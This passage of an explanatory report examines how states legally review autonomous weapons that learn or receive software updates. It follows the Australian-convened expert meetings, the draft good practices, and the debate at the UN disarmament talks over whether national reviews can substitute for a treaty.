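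They also distinguish optimisation from modification. A weapon built to find and shoot targets might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one. Its goal is the same and the risk to civilians is no greater, so it does not need a new review. If it learned to fire when civilians were closer than the original reviewers had assumed, it would need a new review, even if it hit more targets.

The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. A rule against firing near civilians works only if the weapon can detect civilians, and learning may affect that ability too. McFarland and Assaad acknowledge that, in practice, reviewers may not be able to reach a weapon during combat, and that each machine in a large force could learn something different. Researchers are working on systems that report their own changes, so that the state would at least know when to check a weapon.

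### Tanks covered in tyres

In November 2025, two US Army officers, McKee and Colclough, published *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* in Articles of War. It describes a scenario discussed at a symposium that May, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The software needs an update, perhaps within hours, and the enemy will then try something else. The officers see the same cycle of innovation and response in Ukraine.

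McFarland and Assaad's test still helps in this scenario, even though people change the software. The goal is still to find tanks, and the legal question is whether the update puts civilians at greater risk. If the software learns to recognise a tank under the tyres and makes no more mistakes about other vehicles than before, there is a good argument that the original review still holds. If it learns to classify any large object covered in tyres as a tank, it may attack a lorry taking tyres to a garage. Only testing can show which has happened, so the state needs to test every update on a set of civilian vehicles, including ones that are hard to classify. It can prepare that set long before the war.

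The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I but reviews weapons under its own policy. Under current Army rules, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the earlier legal opinion, and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call that office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace. They propose three remedies:

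- Legal advisers in military units could carry out preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval.
- The central office could review the basic system and leave modifications to lawyers at theatre level.
- A central board could fast-track urgent cases, with AI to help sort them.

The theatre-level option fits McFarland and Assaad's limit best, provided the original review states which changes it covers. Preliminary review inside the unit would be faster, but the lawyer would be working beside a commander who badly wants the update. McKee and Colclough leave open how much retraining should trigger a new review.

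Similar questions arise for cyber capabilities, where the weapon may be only software. Copeland and Alec Tattersall wrote a chapter on reviewing autonomous cyber capabilities for a book that Liivoja co-edited and NATO's cyber defence centre published in 2021.

### Relying on the developer's evidence

Copeland's interview on Law and the Future of War covered whether one review is enough for a device that teaches itself, and whether states can rely on developers' own reviews. In his written work, he answers the first question with the governance stage, which continues after the weapon enters service. The second question depends mainly on who is responsible. The company may know the system better than anyone, but the state has the duty to review it and is responsible if the review is wrong.

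Reviewers cannot realistically refuse the developer's help either. In their 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja wrote that companies may hold extensive performance data a reviewer could use, but contracts and proprietary claims can prevent them from sharing it. Their Opinio Juris piece adds other obstacles: fear of liability, military classification and a shortage of reviewers with the technical knowledge to understand what they receive.

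AI systems can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. An enemy who has tampered with that data can also make a system misclassify targets in ways that normal tests do not reveal. A state that relied entirely on the developer's tests could miss both problems, so it has good reason to run some of its own, with scenarios the developer has not seen.

Queensland's work on testing is part of a wider field called assurance, which concerns the evidence that a system will behave as required. In 2024 the University of Queensland published a report by Sanders, Sam Hartridge and Liivoja on a workshop about assurance for military AI. Copeland did not co-write that report or its companion on responsibility, but he and Liivoja co-wrote *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), on the third expert meeting.

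Several of the same people contributed to the Australian Army Journal's special issue on military AI, which Assaad edited with Jessica Dorsey and Neil Renic. The Australian Army Research Centre lists articles by Goussac and Vincent Boulanin on responsible procurement, by Jevglevskaja and Renato Wolf on joint innovation, and by Copeland on legal reviews. The editors argue that competition between states does not justify abandoning legal and safety considerations. Liivoja's contribution, published in 2026, is about predictability, which a reviewer needs before approving any weapon that will keep changing.

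## The expert meetings and the draft good practices

While Copeland was working out how a reviewer should assess an autonomous weapon, some of his Queensland colleagues were collecting what governments had already said on the subject. Their work contributed to three expert meetings that Australia convened between 2023 and 2025, and to a draft list of good practices for states. Over the same years, diplomats at the United Nations were arguing about whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty and whether national reviews could take its place.

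### From state submissions to thirty elements

Rosie Cavdarski, Sanders and Liivoja started with every written submission that states had made to the UN talks from 2013 to 2023. They added some from other participants, including the European Union and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The University of Queensland published two versions of their report in 2023. Sanders and Cavdarski later described the work in Articles of War's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). In ten years, they found, states' positions on legal reviews had hardly developed. The submissions still fell into six themes:

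- whether and why states are obliged to review weapons
- the standards a review of an autonomous weapon should apply
- how reviews relate to other forms of regulation
- what states should disclose and share
- which modifications call for a new review
- how independent the reviewers should be

States disagree even on the first of these. Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Israel are not among them. Buchan notes that the United States has said it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure its weapons are lawful, but does not call them a duty.

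By Buchan's reasoning, both countries still have a narrower duty to review weapons. The duty to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, which Goussac and Liivoja used to justify later reviews, is also customary law, and Buchan thinks a state can't fulfil it without reviewing a weapon before fielding it. Unlike Article 36, this duty would not apply while the state was still studying or developing the weapon, and it would require the reviewer to consider only IHL. A list of good practices doesn't have to settle the disagreement, because a state can follow a practice without accepting that the law requires it.

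The Queensland authors drew 18 discussion points from the six themes for the first expert meeting, which the ADF held in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023. Government representatives, academics and people from industry revised the points and expanded them into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice", which the authors attached to the meeting report. A defence ministry would need the extra detail to use the list, because officials could not tell from a theme such as "modifications" who should inform the lawyers of a software update, or which updates should restart the review.

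The participants did not try to settle whether states should ban autonomous weapons. They reasoned that states would need reviews whatever the UN talks produced, either to check whether a new treaty prohibited a particular weapon or, without a treaty, to check the weapon against existing law.

They also identified six challenges. Two concern what the reviewer must examine. Autonomy belongs to particular functions, which may be spread across several connected systems, so it can be hard to say what counts as part of the weapon. If a drone receives its targets from software on a distant server, for example, a review of the drone alone would miss the software that chooses them. The reviewer also needs more information than usual about the setting in which the weapon will operate.

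The weapon or its surroundings may change during deployment, which blurs the line between a legal review and the advice that military lawyers give during operations. States also have to decide which changes count as a modification that needs another review.

The fifth challenge covers technical features of autonomous weapons that affect how a reviewer can assess compliance. The last is to work out which problems are new to autonomous weapons. Secrecy and a shortage of qualified reviewers, for instance, would also hamper the review of a missile. This distinction is useful for judging proposals for special procedures, including Copeland's, because a state that reviews its ordinary weapons badly would not solve much by adding a functional step.

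### Sydney again, then Geneva

The ADF convened the second meeting in Sydney from 16 to 18 April 2024, and Copeland chaired it. According to the report's summary, which barnoldlaw reprints, experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Sanders and Cavdarski had hoped for a broader range of states this time. The eight that attended are all wealthy, and the report calls the participants "like-minded". China, India, Israel and Russia, which all take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, did not attend. A list drafted by this group may describe good practice accurately but have little influence on the states whose weapons most worry the others.

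Cost is another obstacle to wider use. Sri Lanka's mission (2023) told the UN talks that it agreed reviews were important, but that reviewing autonomous weapons would take considerable money and staff with technical, medical, legal and operational expertise. It added that more sophisticated weapons would need frequent reviews. A government with no full-time weapons reviewer might benefit more from shared training or test data than from a list of 30 elements.

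On the first day in Sydney, government experts described how their states review weapons, particularly how they handle autonomy and artificial intelligence. Sharing this kind of information was a large part of why they met. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* reported that participants in the first meeting had concluded more transparency and information-sharing were key to making legal reviews universal.

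The participants then discussed definitions, the security of autonomous weapons, the role of industry and the need for several kinds of expertise. They also distinguished reviewing a weapon from reviewing a method of using it. For example, a small drone might be unremarkable on its own, but a plan to release 200 of them over a town raises different legal questions. They also discussed the difference between a review as a process and as an outcome.

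Most of what states have made public so far concerns the review process. Liivoja reported in 2024 that Estonia and Finland had formalised their review procedures, France had issued instructions for reviewers, and several other states had updated their guidelines. Outsiders cannot use this information, or Australia's public guide, to check a decision about a particular weapon.

The 2024 report covered the elements of good practice separately. On 26 August 2024, APILS announced a draft called *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It timed the release for the next session of the UN talks and for that year's summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The material had begun as an appendix to a meeting report, and diplomats could now consult it as a separate document.

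The third meeting moved to Geneva, where the Australian Government convened it with APILS on 10 and 11 March 2025. United Nations' *Expert Meeting on Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) gives the venue as the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in the city. The UN talks on autonomous weapons had taken place in Geneva the week before, so delegates could attend both on one trip.

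According to the summary of *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the meeting aimed to improve state practice through voluntary sharing. On the first day, government experts again presented their national practices. The meeting also considered what the ICRC, civil society and academics were doing to support national reviews. Revising the good practices was not a stated aim. APILS does not appear to have published a final version since, and no fourth meeting appears to have taken place in 2026.

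Copeland's role changed over time. It is unclear who chaired the first meeting. He chaired the second but did not write its report, and he co-wrote the report on the third. The published record of that report lists his legal practice, Article 36 Legal, among the authors' affiliations.

His functional review and the 30 elements therefore have separate origins, though they deal with many of the same problems. His 2024 post on the functional review opened a set of articles about issues from the first meeting, which Liivoja and Sean Watts introduced in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). This shows that his idea was part of the discussion, but not that the governments in Sydney adopted it.

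Sanders and Cavdarski called the list "nascent" and hoped that it would gain authority as more states helped to draft it. They also suggested a permanent mechanism for exchanging information, and wrote that reviews were not a "panacea" for the legal problems of autonomous weapons.

### Can national reviews replace a treaty?

Campaigners have long suspected that governments promote legal reviews to avoid new rules. In April 2016 the British campaign group Article 36 explained its objections in a briefing for delegates to the UN talks.

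The campaigners knew of fewer than thirty states with a review process. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty that actually conduct reviews, which would mean that most parties to the Protocol are probably in breach of it. States do not have to tell anyone that they are reviewing a weapon, and no international body checks the result. The campaigners also saw no evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service, but this point is weaker because a state that rejected a weapon would probably keep that secret too.

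They also objected that states review weapons differently. Some consider human rights law, for example, and others do not, so the same weapon could pass in one country and fail in another. Agreed best practices might narrow the differences, but no state would have to follow them. Other countries would also have no say, even though the consequences of autonomous weapons would reach far beyond the states that own them.

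The campaigners' deeper objection, which better procedures would not resolve, was that reviewers look at one weapon at a time. The campaigners saw autonomous weapons as a gradual loss of human control over force, and they feared that each approval would make the next one easier. A state might approve an armed vehicle for an airfield, then a similar one for a border road, and then one for a town, without anyone having to decide whether machines should patrol among civilians at all. The campaigners thought this decision belonged to governments acting together, not to a small team of lawyers. Reviewers also had no agreed rule to apply on how much human control the law requires.

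In the briefing, the campaigners still called for states to improve their reviews of all weapons, separately from the debate on autonomy. With Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, they had looked at how British and European regulators handle medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. They thought weapons reviewers could learn from regimes that assess a product in several phases and reassess it when new evidence of harm appears. Copeland's three stages are similar. The campaigners also saw benefits in having independent bodies enforce compliance, whereas under Copeland's scheme the state still judges its own weapon.

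Liivoja accepted much of this criticism in the last post of Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series*. He agreed that reviews are rare and mostly secret, and that each state's reading of the law affects the result. He also acknowledged that the states most enthusiastic about reviews in the early UN talks had been "dead set against" binding rules, which naturally made others suspicious.

But Liivoja argued that states do not have to choose between reviews and new law. A reviewer checks a weapon against all the international law that binds the state, which would include any future treaty on autonomous weapons. A government might not need a rigorous procedure for a simple weapon. Anti-personnel mines are uncomplicated and the treaty banning them defines them concisely, so basic legal advice at the time of purchase may be enough. But if states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, or required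 a certain kind of human control, someone would have to examine the software, the tests and the planned use to find out whether a weapon complied. In his view, a treaty would have little effect without national reviews to apply it.

This argument shows convincingly that a treaty needs reviews, but not that reviews are enough without a treaty. The 2016 briefing argued that agreed rules would, in turn, help reviewers by making clear what states had already declared illegal. The two positions are therefore compatible in law, and the disagreement is about priorities. The campaigners thought that work on reviews would use up time and money that should go towards a treaty. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) still treated the UN talks mainly as preparation for treaty negotiations.

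Liivoja's argument also makes the secrecy of reviews a bigger problem. If a treaty depends on national reviews, a government that wants a prohibited weapon can have its own officials decide in private that the treaty does not cover it. Supporters of a treaty therefore have as much reason as anyone to want the Australian meetings to make reviews more open.

### Reviews in the UN talks

States set up the GGE in 2016. It is open to all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and works by consensus, so one government can block any wording. It has nevertheless agreed on several statements about legal reviews.

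One of the guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 repeats Article 36 almost word for word. The drafters tied the principle to each state's existing obligations so that countries outside the Protocol could accept it. They also referred to new weapons in general, partly because some states worried that naming autonomous weapons would legitimise them.

The GGE was more specific in 2023, when it agreed that reviewers should consider an autonomous weapon's performance, purpose and possible targets. It added that exchanging best practices could improve assessments. Liivoja attributes the mild wording on exchange to worries about national security and commercial secrets. Australia could still cite the text when it invited other governments to share their practice.

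From 2024 the GGE worked on a single "rolling text", a set of elements for a possible instrument that might or might not be binding. The group had agreed only provisionally to the wording of the 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed.

Human control was the hardest issue. As the final session opened, a former member of the US delegation wrote in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that the text required "human judgment and control", but that this did not mean constant direct control. The right level would depend on the setting and the weapon's capabilities. At the session in March, the United States had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Under either wording, a reviewer assessing the airfield vehicle would have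 to decide how closely an operator must watch it, and two states could easily decide differently.

Delegates also disagreed about the legal force of the measures in the fourth part of the text, which appears to include legal reviews. That part began with "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete those words because it wanted the text to become a binding instrument. A binding rule on reviews would largely repeat a duty that parties to the Protocol already have. It would make more difference to a country like the United States, if that country agreed to join.

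One delegation attached "particular importance" to keeping the provisions on reviews, including for substantially modified systems, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript of talks on a later draft. The experts in Sydney had discussed the same problem of software that changes. The ICRC urged the GGE to adopt the draft report with all its elements and add further ones, and said that states should now negotiate a treaty.

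By the end of the March session, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September "heavily watered-down" and blames Russia and the United States for weakening it. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty.

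The next decision fell to the Convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to try for one within a year.

The plan failed within the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that the instrument would mostly clarify or codify existing law. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

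States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target of 2028. They left open whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the outcome could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

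New Zealand and the United States both sent experts to Sydney in 2024, but two years later they took opposite sides on a treaty. This gives Liivoja some support, since New Zealand evidently did not see work on reviews as a substitute for new rules. It also fits the campaigners' warning that better reviews would not bring reluctant governments closer to a treaty.

States that want binding rules sooner may now look outside the Convention. Before the GGE's last session, the former US delegate had described two ways to do this, through the UN General Assembly or through a separate process led by willing states. Neither would need Russian or American consent, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. New Zealand's reviewers might then have to reject a weapon that US reviewers could approve, even if both had followed the same good practices. The former delegate warned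 that such differences could make it harder for allied forces to operate together.
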